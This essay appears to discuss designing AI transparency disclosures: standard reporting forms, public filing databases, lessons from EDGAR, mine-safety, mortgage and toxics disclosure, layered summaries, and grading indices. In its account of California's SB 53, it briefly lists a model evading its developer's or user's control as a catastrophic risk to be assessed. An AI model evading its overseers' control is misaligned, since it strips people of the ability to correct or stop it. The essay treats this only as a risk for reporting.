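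Platforms had to publish those transparency reports regularly, but each could choose its own layout and categories. In November 2024 the Commission adopted compulsory templates. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. Platforms now use common categories and reporting periods and publish their figures as spreadsheets. Researchers can therefore compare two companies' figures for the same category, although one company's moderators may still treat a post as hate speech when another's would allow it.

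### Zero, blank and "not measured"

X reported to the EU database that it made none of its moderation decisions automatically. A program reading the data would treat this as a true zero, but a company that doesn't record how it makes decisions might enter the same thing. xAI's silence about child sexual abuse material is similarly unclear, because the company may have taken no steps to remove it or may have taken some and not mentioned them.

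A form can prevent this by requiring an answer in every field and offering separate codes for "none", "not measured", "not applicable" and "withheld". A developer that answers "not measured" should have to say why, because otherwise it will look safer than a competitor that ran the test and found a problem. The EU template allows "not known" for the dates of some datasets but has no set of codes that applies to every field.

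The file format also matters. The EU template is a Word document, and companies have posted their summaries as web pages, PDFs and plain text files. A researcher who wants to compare 80 summaries has to copy out the answers. The Commission says in its notice that it aims to provide the template as an online form, which could check for blanks and produce a data file with little extra work for companies.

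### Rewriting SB 53's summary of catastrophic risk

A large developer might try to meet SB 53's requirement to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments by writing, "We assessed the model under our framework, with input from outside experts, and found the risks acceptable." That sentence mentions all four required points (the assessments, their results, the outside evaluators and the framework), but the reporter and researcher described earlier could do almost nothing with it.

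The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The form below would need a separate record for each of these dangers for each version of the model. The example is invented.

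| Field | Rule for filling it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version released, not the name of a family | Model A, version 2.1 |
| Danger | One from the act's definition | Biological weapon |
| Assessment | "Completed", "partly completed", "relied on an earlier model" or "not done"; a reason for any answer but the first | Completed |
| Dates | First and last day of testing | 1 to 19 February 2027 |
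| Threshold | The wording in the framework, the framework's date, and the date the wording last changed | "Gives a novice substantial help"; 30 November 2026; unchanged since 4 March 2026 |
| Result | "Below", "at or above", "could not rule out" or "no threshold set" | Could not rule out |
| Change since the last model | "Higher", "lower", "about the same" or "not comparable" | Higher |
| Days of testing work | Person-days by outside evaluators, and by everyone | 30 of 300 |
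| Outside evaluators | Each one's name, and whether it agreed with the result | Evaluator B: agreed |
| Framework steps not completed | The number, then each step and the reason; 0 if none | 1: second review, reviewer unavailable |
| Evidence | A link to the detailed test results | Link |
| Fields withheld | The name of each field and the legal reason; "none" if none | None |

The invented sentence and the record could describe the same assessment, but only the record shows that the developer couldn't rule out the danger, that it skipped a review, and that outsiders did a tenth of the work. A newspaper could turn the record into a short paragraph, and a program could compare it with records from other companies. The link provides the technical detail a researcher needs to judge the result.

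A developer could publish this record today as part of its transparency report, but it would gain little because its rivals could still describe their risks as acceptable. That is a good reason for a state to require the form from every developer.

### What fixed fields lose

A company can fill in every field correctly and still tell readers little that matters. For example, "below threshold" is an easy answer if the developer has set the threshold very high. The fields also leave out the argument for releasing the model, which may depend on how several safeguards work together. The form should therefore keep one free-text box for a specific question, such as "What is the strongest reason to think this result is wrong?", because companies would use a general comments box for marketing.

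Fields also become outdated as the technology changes. The EU's top band for the amount of training text was out of date before the Commission published it, and a list of known dangers will miss new ones. An "other" category helps only if companies must explain what they mean by it. If many companies report the same thing under "other", the agency should give it its own field.

Changing a form makes it harder to compare one year with the next. The Commission revised the categories in its content-moderation database in July 2025 to match the new templates, so anyone following a trend across that date has to match old categories to new ones. An agency can make comparison easier by numbering each version of its form, changing it at most once a year, and collecting both the old and new fields for one reporting period after a change.

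## Turning raw filings into a searchable public database

Even if every developer fills in the same form, the filings are still separate documents. A reporter who wants to compare five companies, or follow one company for three years, needs all the answers in one database. The agency that receives the filings can build one in eight steps.

| Step | What the agency does | An example with AI filings |
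|---|---|---|
| Collect | Keeps a list of who must file, and saves a dated copy of everything that arrives | Copies each system card on the day it appears |
| Validate | Looks for blanks, impossible values and sudden changes, and asks the company about them | Queries a record with 30 days of outside testing out of a total of 20 |
| Identify | Gives each company, product and filing a permanent number | Numbers each model, so that a change of name doesn't hide it |
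| Link | Joins records that share a number | Connects a model to its developer, its framework and the model before it |
| Convert | Puts figures into the same units and keeps the originals | Stores "3 × 10^26 FLOP" and "300 septillion operations" as the same number |
| Keep old versions | Saves each version with its dates | Shows which framework applied on the day of release |
| Publish | Offers the whole database for download, and a page for searching it | Lets a researcher analyse every model and a citizen look up one |
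| Correct | Takes reports of errors, and shows what changed and when | Puts a revised test score beside the old one, with the reason |

American agencies have often published filings mostly as they arrived and left the later steps to universities, campaign groups and newspapers. Some of these outsiders did the work very well, but they can't order a company to fix a mistake in its filing.

### How company accounts got onto the internet

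American companies that sell shares to the public have had to disclose their accounts since the 1930s, but for decades the accounts were hard to obtain. Companies sent paper copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which kept one or two of each in reading rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. Files often went missing. People could instead pay a commercial supplier. *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) cites one that charged $125 a month, plus $39 an hour, 2.5 cents a line and up to $51 a search.

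In April 1993, the SEC began moving companies to EDGAR, an electronic filing system, in ten groups, starting with the largest companies. The last group joined in May 1996. The system cost about $111 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Orders Companies to Report to ‘Edgar’*. At first the public had no free access, and a private company, Mead Data, held the exclusive right to distribute the filings.

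Carl Malamud, who directed the Internet Multicasting Service, used a government research grant and help from New York University to put the SEC's EDGAR filings online, where anyone with an internet connection could read them. He announced the database on 17 January 1994 in the Internet Multicasting Service's *EDGAR Database Available* (1994). Mead supplied the filings on tape a day late. The SEC opened its own site in September 1995 and acknowledged that Malamud had "played a critical role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC to Open Investment Information Site on World Wide Web* (1995).

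*The EDGAR Project*, by Ginsburg, Kambil and Eisner, describes how the university team made the filings easier to use. Annual reports were large files for the connections of the time, so the team wrote programs that added a table of contents and let people download one part of a filing, such as the section on executives' pay. They also built a search that listed every company in which a chosen investor had acquired a stake of at least 5 per cent. The search was possible because the SEC gave each filer a permanent code.

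The SEC's forms had no unique code for each person, so a program couldn't reliably count how many boards a director sat on. One person's name might be spelled several ways, and two people might share a name. AI filings could have the same problem with outside evaluators. If one system card names a testing company and another names its parent, a reader may not notice that two rival developers rely on the same evaluator.

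Because companies joined EDGAR in stages, economists could compare those already online with those still waiting. Goldstein and colleagues found that joining raised a company's investment by about 9 per cent, partly by making it cheaper to raise money from shareholders. *Informing the Market* (Gao, Huang and Goldstein, 2020) found that individual investors' trades predicted later share returns better, and that professional analysts produced more forecasts and more accurate ones. Easier access may not explain all of this. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that companies that expected more readers may also have written better reports.

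### Labelling each number

An electronic document that people can read easily may still be hard for a program to use. To find a company's profit, for example, the program has to work out which table and row to look in. The SEC therefore began requiring companies in 2009 to attach a standard label to each figure, using a format called XBRL. Extending this to AI would mean labelling each test score with the name of the test, the model version and the unit.

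Studies of the labels have had mixed results. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more figures in the footnotes to their accounts once they had to label them in detail. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts’ information environment?* reports that analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings became more accurate. But *Does XBRL help improve data processing efficiency?* found no significant change in how quickly Compustat, a commercial database, processed annual reports.

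The labels also seem to have put small investors at a disadvantage at first, according to research that Goldstein and colleagues review. A likely reason is that professional investors already had software that could use the labels. An agency that publishes only a data file may similarly help large companies and well-funded researchers first, so it should release a simple search page with the file.

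Every type of filing also needs to go online. *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure* (2023), a doctoral thesis, describes filings that the SEC kept accepting on paper and left in its reading room long after EDGAR opened. A private company digitised them and sold them to institutional clients.

### A test with mine-safety records

Building a searchable database would be wasted work if people who wanted the information could find it without one. A 2010 change in American law gave economists an unusually good way to test whether they could.

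In April 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a requirement to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, that SEC-registered companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records cover serious citations (formal notices that a mine has broken a safety rule), proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, most of these companies must also tell investors within four business days. This information was already public, because the federal mine-safety regulator had been posting inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day.

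Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow the new rule with mines whose owners did not. They measured how much each group changed after the law took effect and subtracted one change from the other, so that anything affecting all mines equally, such as better equipment, would cancel out. The figures below come from their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, which covers 2002 to 2013. Its analysis of citations includes 2,726 mines whose owners had to follow the rule and 23,533 whose owners did not.

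| Outcome | Change relative to mines outside the rule |
|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | Down 11%, or about one fewer in every 100 hours |
| Injuries per hour worked | Down 13% |
| Labour costs in coal mines | Up by about 0.9% of revenue |

The fall in citations alone would be weak evidence, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a citation could embarrass a listed company. The fall in injuries suggests that the mines became safer, although mines report their own injuries and some may have started underreporting them.

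Public anger after the accident might also have fallen hardest on large, well-known companies. To check this, the researchers looked at a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to it in the same way, and they had followed similar trends before 2010. The new reporting rule is therefore the most plausible explanation for the gap that opened afterwards.

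The regulator's website listed each mine separately, and the owner it named was often a subsidiary or a joint venture. To judge a parent company, a reader had to find out which mines it owned, and the average company in the study owned about 24. The financial reports showed which mines each parent owned. Ogletree's *Final Rule* explains that companies must list each mine under the regulator's identification number, so readers can match the two sources.

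The rule also put the records in front of investors and required executives to sign the reports. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of adding up the mines' records. Investors did respond, though, with share prices falling by 0.41 per cent on average when a company announced an imminent-danger order. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much after such an announcement as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website.

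A state could apply the same idea to AI by requiring developers to put a short safety record, with a link to the full filing, in documents that people already read before making a decision. Business customers could see it in their contracts, and investors could see it in the annual report.

### Linking mortgage records to the census

Linking filings to other data can answer questions that the filings alone can't. In May 1988, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published "The Color of Money", Bill Dedman's series on mortgage lending in Atlanta. At the time, lenders had to disclose the number and total value of their home loans in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, but not the race of the borrowers.

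Dedman linked six years of these disclosures to census figures on race, income and housing, matching them by census tract. Banks and savings institutions had made about five times as many loans per 1,000 homes in white neighbourhoods as in black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The disclosures supplied only the number of loans, so Dedman relied on the census for the number of homes and for all the data needed to choose comparable neighbourhoods.

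The totals couldn't show whether banks had turned black applicants away or whether few had applied. In 1989, Congress changed the law to require lenders to record each application separately, with the applicant's race, sex and income, and the lender's decision. Reporters could then compare how often a bank refused black and white applicants with similar incomes. The first national figures, for 1990, showed that lenders refused black applicants more than twice as often as white ones.

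Banks replied that the records left out credit histories, so the applicants they refused might have been riskier. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then obtained credit histories and other details from lenders in their area. Accounting for these narrowed the gap but did not close it. Most lenders now give each application a permanent number that begins with the lender's own code, but the public data omits this number to protect borrowers' privacy.

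The database should hold a separate record for each safety test, so a filing that describes 40 tests should produce 40 records. A researcher who later suspects that one evaluator's methods are too easy can then find that evaluator's tests in every company's filings. If the agency stored only the total number of tests each company passed, the researcher couldn't do this, and later readers would be limited to the questions the agency had anticipated.

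### Turning pounds into risk

A 1986 law requires American factories to report their toxic releases each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory, which for years gave the public little except the number of pounds released of each chemical. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how the EPA decided not to add information about toxicity or exposure, even though the chemical industry urged it to. In the early years, government investigators suggested that more than a third of the factories required to report had not. The EPA needed a list of expected filers so it could follow up with those that hadn't reported, much like the list of missing training summaries that AI Accountability Lab now keeps.

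Bill Pease, a community organiser with training in toxicology, filled part of the gap in 1998 with a website called Scorecard. It added toxicity information, drew maps and ranked polluters. Visitors could search by postcode, although the results covered their whole county. The site cost $1.5 million to start. Its risk scores were controversial, partly because an environmental campaign group ran the site.

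The EPA also wanted a better measure than pounds, and EPA (2024) describes the model that came out of this, Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI). For each release of a chemical, the model uses weather data and details of the factory to estimate where the chemical goes and how much of it people take in. EPA then calculates a score:

Score = toxicity weight × estimated dose × number of people exposed

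Suppose one factory releases 10,000 pounds of a chemical with a toxicity weight of 1 near 1,000 people. Another releases 100 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 1,000 near 20,000 people. If each pound gives every person nearby the same dose, the second factory's score is 200 times the first's, but a ranking by pounds would put the first factory higher.

The score shows which releases to investigate first. It has no unit and doesn't predict how many people will become ill. It can change for reasons outside a factory's control. *Technical Information*, an EPA page from 2008, warns that a factory's contribution can rise because more people have moved nearby, and that results are more certain for the whole country than for a single factory.

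### ProPublica's map of cancer risk

The American news organisation ProPublica used RSEI to estimate how much extra cancer risk industrial air pollution creates in a particular place, which the scores do not show. The EPA judged risks from particular facilities and types of equipment separately, so it could find several factories acceptable individually even if their combined pollution was not.

ProPublica didn't use the scores. It took RSEI's estimates of the concentration of each chemical in the air, which cover the country in squares 810 metres wide, and worked through four steps:

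1. It kept the 105 air pollutants for which there was an official estimate of cancer risk.
2. In each square, it multiplied each chemical's concentration by the risk from breathing one unit of that chemical for a lifetime.
3. It added up the results for all the chemicals and factories, then averaged them over 2014 to 2018.
4. It marked squares where the total was at least 1 in 100,000, and joined neighbouring ones into "hot spots".

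For example, if one chemical adds a risk of 5 in a million and another adds 8 in a million, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they add 13 in a million, or 1.3 in 100,000, so the square appears on the map.

The map, published in November 2021, showed more than 1,000 hot spots. Planetizen's *Mapping Cancer Risk From Toxic Air Pollution* (2021) quotes ProPublica's estimate that 250,000 people living in them may face a risk above the level the EPA considers acceptable. Some of the hot spots were already notorious, but residents of Laredo, Texas, had not known about the ethylene oxide in their air.

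The EPA had already published the estimates behind the map, but its interface made it hard to see where the pollution went or how serious it was. ProPublica could build something clearer because the EPA also released the detailed data in bulk. Five years of data came to about 7 billion rows, and early searches took up to a week and often failed. A database of AI filings would be tiny by comparison, so cost is a poor reason for an agency not to offer all of it for download.

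Identifying the companies responsible took extra work. LyondellBasell, for instance, owned several plants under the name "Equistar Chemicals LP". ProPublica checked its list of owners against one that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had compiled for their own ranking. The two rankings differ, partly because the researchers counted the people affected and ProPublica measured the area of land where people live. Both measures are valid, but the choice between them would greatly change how a company with one plant in a city ranks against a company with several in the countryside.

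### Judgements and errors inside an official number

Some of the EPA's assumptions are hard to see in its results. Chromium released into the air can be in a form that causes cancer or one not known to, but factories report only the total. In RSEI, the EPA therefore assumes a cancer-causing share for each industry, or 34 per cent where it has no industry code. The EPA says it makes worst-case assumptions about metals to help identify possible problems, and that the actual toxicity may be lower. A few factories told ProPublica that they released none of the cancer-causing form but had no way to report this, a problem that one extra field in the filing would have solved.

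Ranges cause another problem. A factory may report some small releases as "11 to 499 pounds", which RSEI treats as 250. That is about 23 times the true amount if the factory released 11 pounds, and about half the true amount if it released 499. The database should store the range as well as the midpoint, so that users can see how much of the precision comes from the EPA rather than the factory.

Outright errors in filings can also reach published analyses. Boeing misreported its releases, and the mistake passed from its form into the EPA's inventory, then through RSEI into ProPublica's calculations. As a result, ProPublica's first analysis appeared to show that Boeing was substantially raising cancer risk across Portland, Oregon. ProPublica discovered the error by interviewing people and comparing the figures with state records.

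Its reporters then tried to check the figures for the 200 facilities with the highest results. They contacted 193, and 109 replied. Of those, 71 per cent said their figures were correct and 29 per cent found errors. Some had reported the amount of a chemical they bought as the amount they released. The EPA checks the filings every year, including for large changes from the previous year, but it had still missed serious mistakes in filings from some of the country's most toxic plants.

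ProPublica later corrected the map again when more companies came forward, and released its data for others to use. Anyone who had copied the earlier figures would still have the old errors. A database can limit this problem by giving each filing a version number, which anyone who makes a table or map from it should cite. When a company corrects its filing, the agency can then publish a list of changes so that people who used the old version can check whether their results are affected.

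Old versions also let readers check earlier claims. The EPA recalculates RSEI for every past year when it updates the model, so a factory's result for 2016 may change in 2026 even though what it released in 2016 has not. A newspaper that quoted the old result would seem to have made a mistake unless the earlier version were still available.

For AI, an agency can safely convert units and calculate simple rates, as long as it keeps the original answers. It should be much more cautious about a single danger score. RSEI's weights are based on decades of toxicology. Nobody has an equivalent basis for deciding how much weight to give a model's hacking skill relative to its knowledge of biology, and an official score would make a guess look like a measurement. Outsiders can publish their own rankings, as Scorecard did, and readers can choose among them.

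### A record for one model with two names

An AI database can't identify models by name alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. If a database listed them as separate models, it would count the training compute twice. Merging them into one entry would mix up their safeguards, and a bank buying Fable might then rely on a test of Mythos.

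The solution is to give separate numbers to the model, each of its releases and each set of safeguards. The numbers in the example below are invented.

| Field | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | D-04 (Anthropic) | D-04 (Anthropic) |
| Model | M-127 | M-127 |
| Release | R-311 | R-312 |
| Release date | 1 September 2026 | Its own date, even if it is the same |
| Previous release | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
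| Safeguards | S-540, with start and end dates | S-541, with start and end dates |
| Training compute | One entry for M-127: a figure, or "not published" | The same entry |
| Framework | Saved copy of the version in force on the release date | Saved copy of the version in force on its own release date |
| Transparency report | Filing number, date received and saved copy | The same filing number if one report covers both |
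| Test results | One record per test, with M-127 and either S-540 or "no safeguards" | One record per test, with M-127 and either S-541 or "no safeguards" |
| Outside evaluators | A permanent number for each | A permanent number for each |
| Incidents | Linked to R-311 and the safeguards in force that day | Linked to R-312 and the safeguards in force that day |
| Corrections | Old value, new value, date and reason | Old value, new value, date and reason |

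Suppose an evaluator gets dangerous answers to 40 of 100 requests without safeguards, and to 2 of 100 with Fable's safeguards on. The first result is evidence about the model behind both Fable and Mythos, and matters to anyone worried about theft of its weights. The second is evidence about what a Fable customer can do, but is weak evidence about Mythos. If the records listed only the model's name, a reporter who found both figures could reasonably but wrongly conclude that one was false.

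The database also needs rules for when each number changes. If Anthropic trains the model further, its weights change and it needs a new model number. If Anthropic only adjusts Fable's safeguards, the model and release keep their numbers and the safeguards get a new one. If it renames the product, the numbers stay the same. A researcher studying an incident on 10 October could then find the safeguards that were in place that day, even if Anthropic had replaced them a week later.

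Much of this record could come from documents that developers already have to publish. But outsiders usually can't tell from a product's name, or from using it, whether it shares weights with another product or whether the developer has changed the product's safeguards. The form has to require developers to report both, and to update their answers when either changes.

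## Designing and testing the pages that people read

Someone has to design pages that suit each reader, then check that readers understand them, because a citizen who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one will not search a database.

Sunstein (2010) wrote *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools* to advise American agencies on disclosure when he ran the White House office that reviews regulations. The memo distinguishes summary disclosure from full disclosure. Summary disclosure gives people a few clear facts when they are about to decide, as the fuel-economy label on a new car does. Full disclosure releases everything relevant, often including the underlying data, so that people with technical skills can analyse and repackage it. An agency can use both, with a label in the showroom and the complete figures online.

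### Three layers for one model

AI filings need a layer between these two, because a reporter wants more than a summary but may have only an afternoon to read. The example below uses the invented record for Model A from the section on reporting forms.

| Layer | Main reader | What the page shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Citizen | A few sentences on each major danger | The developer could not rule out that Model A would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It judged the risk higher than for its previous model. |
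| Comparison | Reporter | The same fields for several models, side by side | Model A, its predecessor and three rivals, with each one's result, threshold and skipped steps |
| Full record | Researcher | Every field and test, with a file to download | The attempts, scores, tools and safeguards for each test of Model A |

Each sentence in the summary should link to the field it came from. The agency should also write one standard sentence for each coded answer, such as "could not rule out", and use it for every company, so that a developer doesn't look safer just because it has better writers.

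The comparison page is the hardest to design. Weil and colleagues praise the 2011 American fuel-economy label for showing how a car performs against other vehicles. Miles per gallon means the same thing for every car, but AI developers set their own thresholds, so the page should print each threshold beside the result. Colouring every "below threshold" result green would hide the differences between those thresholds.

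Sunstein also says that warnings work best when people know what to do about them. The summary of Model A could link to the reader's state representative and to any open consultation on the rules.

### Ten rounds of mortgage forms

The most thorough example of this kind of design is the American mortgage form mentioned earlier. In 2010 Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to combine two overlapping sets of loan disclosures. The Bureau hired a design firm, whose account of the work, Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2012), describes a procedure that an AI agency could copy:

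1. Decide what readers must be able to do. Borrowers had to understand a loan, compare it with another, and choose.
2. Draft several rough versions.
3. Interview people while they use a draft for a realistic task, such as choosing between two loans.
4. Revise the draft and test it on new people in another place.
5. Compare the finished version with the old one in a controlled experiment.

The team held ten rounds of interviews between May 2011 and March 2012. It tested the Loan Estimate (which borrowers receive after applying) in five rounds, the Closing Disclosure (which they receive before signing) in two, and both forms together in three. Each round was in a new city except the last, which was in Baltimore again. The team also interviewed people from the lending industry, because borrowers often ask a loan officer to explain the form. An AI agency should likewise test its pages on journalists,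 because readers may rely on them for explanations.

The first page of the Loan Estimate summarises the loan, and the next two give the details. These three pages replaced at least seven. A column beside the loan amount, interest rate and monthly payment is headed "Can this amount increase after closing?", with "yes" or "no" in capitals. The designers left out colour and put educational material on a website. They gave the Closing Disclosure the same layout so that a borrower who had learned to read one form could read the other. An AI agency could use one layout for every model's summary, so that a citizen who has read one knows where to look in the next.

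### The controlled comparison

Interviews show designers where people get confused, but they can't show whether a new form is better than the old one. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports an experiment that compared old and new loan forms. In May and June 2013, 858 people in 20 places answered questions about sample loans, about half using the old forms and half the new ones. Some had borrowed recently and others had not. The sample loans included fixed and adjustable rates, with easy and difficult terms. Each person had about an hour for 48 questions, of which 39 counted towards the main result.

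| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understand one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Understand the final terms | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |

The overall gain was 16.9 percentage points and was similar for experienced and inexperienced borrowers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called this a 28.8 per cent improvement in its announcement, *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers*. That figure is roughly the gain divided by the old score, but a reader could easily misread it as almost 29 more correct answers in every 100.

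The scoring slightly exaggerated the gain. If people got one question wrong and therefore skipped the follow-up, the researchers marked both wrong. On the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the gain was 14.8 points. The largest gain on any topic, 38.4 points for mortgage insurance, came entirely from one question that people could skip.

The old forms did better on only four questions, and the difference was statistically significant on only one, about closing costs. Testing 39 questions at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about two significant differences by chance, on average, even if the forms were equally good. The Bureau still looked into why people had answered wrongly, changed the form and tested the change in another round of interviews before issuing the final rule.

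### The same form in use

The study took place in quiet, supervised rooms, but a borrower at a real closing has dozens of other documents to read and may have a loan officer waiting for a signature. The new forms came into use in October 2015, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020) reviewed how well they had worked.

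Borrowers who took out a mortgage after the change were more likely to say that their forms were easy to understand, but loan officers reported that consumers found the new forms harder to understand. Neither finding is strong, because borrowers may think they understand a form when they don't, and the loan officers were volunteers recalling events from at least four years earlier. More borrowers reported applying to a second lender, though most still applied to only one. Fewer shopped around for a closing agent. The Bureau concluded that the evidence on understanding was "mixed, but leans positive".

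A typical lender estimated that changing the form cost $146 for each mortgage it made in 2015, mostly for computer systems, policies and training. Changing a form is expensive once companies have built systems around it, so it is better to find the confusing parts before then.

### Privacy labels that were clear but wrong

Research on privacy policies shows that adding a short version can make understanding worse. In 2009 Aleecia McDonald and colleagues tested companies' privacy policies in three formats on 749 internet users. One format was layered, with a standard short notice in front of the full policy. People found answers faster with it than with an ordinary policy, but they were less accurate, likely because they stopped at the short notice even when the answer was in the full policy. Nobody reliably understood the companies' practices in any format.

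Putting the whole policy into a standard format worked better. In 2010 Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested a "nutrition label" for privacy, a table with types of data down the side, uses across the top, and a symbol in each cell. In an online study of 764 people, this label and two shorter standard formats helped readers find information faster and more accurately. An AI summary should therefore list every major danger and mark those that were not tested as "not tested".

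Apple began showing privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. App developers fill in the labels themselves. Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* checked about two dozen of Apple's labels in early 2021 and found more than a dozen misleading or false. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies, and found discrepancies for nearly 80 per cent of the apps. Each app's developer is responsible for both the label and the policy, so a discrepancy doesn't show which one was wrong.

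A clear label makes a false claim easier to believe, so the summary of an AI model should show beside each claim, in equally large type, whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

### Britain's records of government algorithms

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a two-tier template for describing its own AI. Public bodies use it to explain the algorithms that help them make decisions. The first tier is a short description for the general public, and the second gives specialists the technical details. UKAuthority's *CDDO and CDEI update algorithmic transparency standard* reports that officials revised the template after pilot projects and a public engagement study.

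Few public bodies used the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) put the total at 125. An unofficial count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives 136 records from 73 public bodies.

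The middle layer is missing. Tesseract Academy complains that the government publishes the records one at a time, so readers can see each tool but not the pattern. The official search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lets people filter by organisation, function, stage of development and region, but some of the categories overlap. The stages include "Beta/Pilot", "Private Beta" and "Public Beta", so someone who selects only the first may miss tools in public trials. The regions include London, England, England and Wales, Great Britain and the UK. Unless the filter adds the wider areas automatically, a Londoner has to select all five to find the tools that might affect her. An hour spent watching a few people use the page would probably reveal both problems.

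It is less clear whether people understand the records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that officials analysed published records in March 2026 to determine how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results. Reading the records can show whether they are complete and plainly written, but measuring understanding requires questioning readers. Trust is also a poor target, because an honest record of a badly tested tool should reduce it.

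California doesn't require even this much. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's transparency as "partial" because the law produces many disclosures but includes no way to check that readers understand them. There seems to be no published test of system cards on ordinary readers comparable to the mortgage study.

### What a letter grade hides

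A letter grade is about as short as a summary can be. Most people know what a C means at school, just as diners know what it means in a restaurant window. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave nine AI companies grades in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades for each area and averaged the six areas to get an overall score. Here are six of the nine companies and three of the six areas:

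| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |

A busy reader can see from the grades that the experts thought even the best company was mediocre. The experts graded against fixed standards, so the companies could all have done well or all have failed.

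The letter grades don't show how close some companies were to the next grade. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. A headline could fairly report that OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition, but either of two changes to the assessment could account for such a narrow miss. The institute had added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel.

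They also hide disagreement among the experts. If one gives an A and another an F, the average is a C, the same as if both had given a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which happened.

The choice of weights matters more. The institute counts its six areas equally, and each expert decides how much each indicator matters within an area. A reader who cares mainly about harm that AI is already causing might give current harms half the weight and the other five areas a tenth each. On the published figures, Z.ai would then score about 1.3 and Meta about 1.1, which reverses their order. Neither set of weights is correct. A page that let readers change the weights would show them how the ranking depends on that choice.

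Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies' grades for information sharing can depend on whether they answered the institute's survey and whether they endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer that published everything about its models could therefore lose marks for openness because it disagreed with the statement.

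The institute also acknowledges that its grades rely mainly on public information and that it can't easily tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, is meant to measure only disclosure. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades apply to companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its readers, many of whom buy software, that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

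The institute publishes its evidence and the grades for each area, so a determined reader can find most of these problems. Grades for separate areas would be a better starting point for an official page than one overall letter grade.

### A test plan for Model A

To find out whether its summary of Model A is clearer than the paragraph in the developer's system card, an agency should begin with about ten interviews. In each one, a person reads the draft aloud and explains what they think it means.

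A hurried reader may well take the sentence "Evaluator B agreed with the result" to mean that the evaluator agreed the model was safe. The result was that the developer could not rule out the danger, so "Evaluator B could not rule it out either" would be clearer. On the comparison page, a reporter might confuse two dates and accuse the company of moving the threshold just before the test. The framework is dated 30 November 2026, two months before testing began, but the developer last changed the threshold in March.

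After revising the pages, the agency can run the experiment. It assigns people at random to read the system-card paragraph or the new summary, then asks both groups the same main question: "What did the outside evaluator conclude about the danger?" The question should have at least four possible answers, including "the page doesn't say", because readers who guess would get a yes-or-no question right about half the time.

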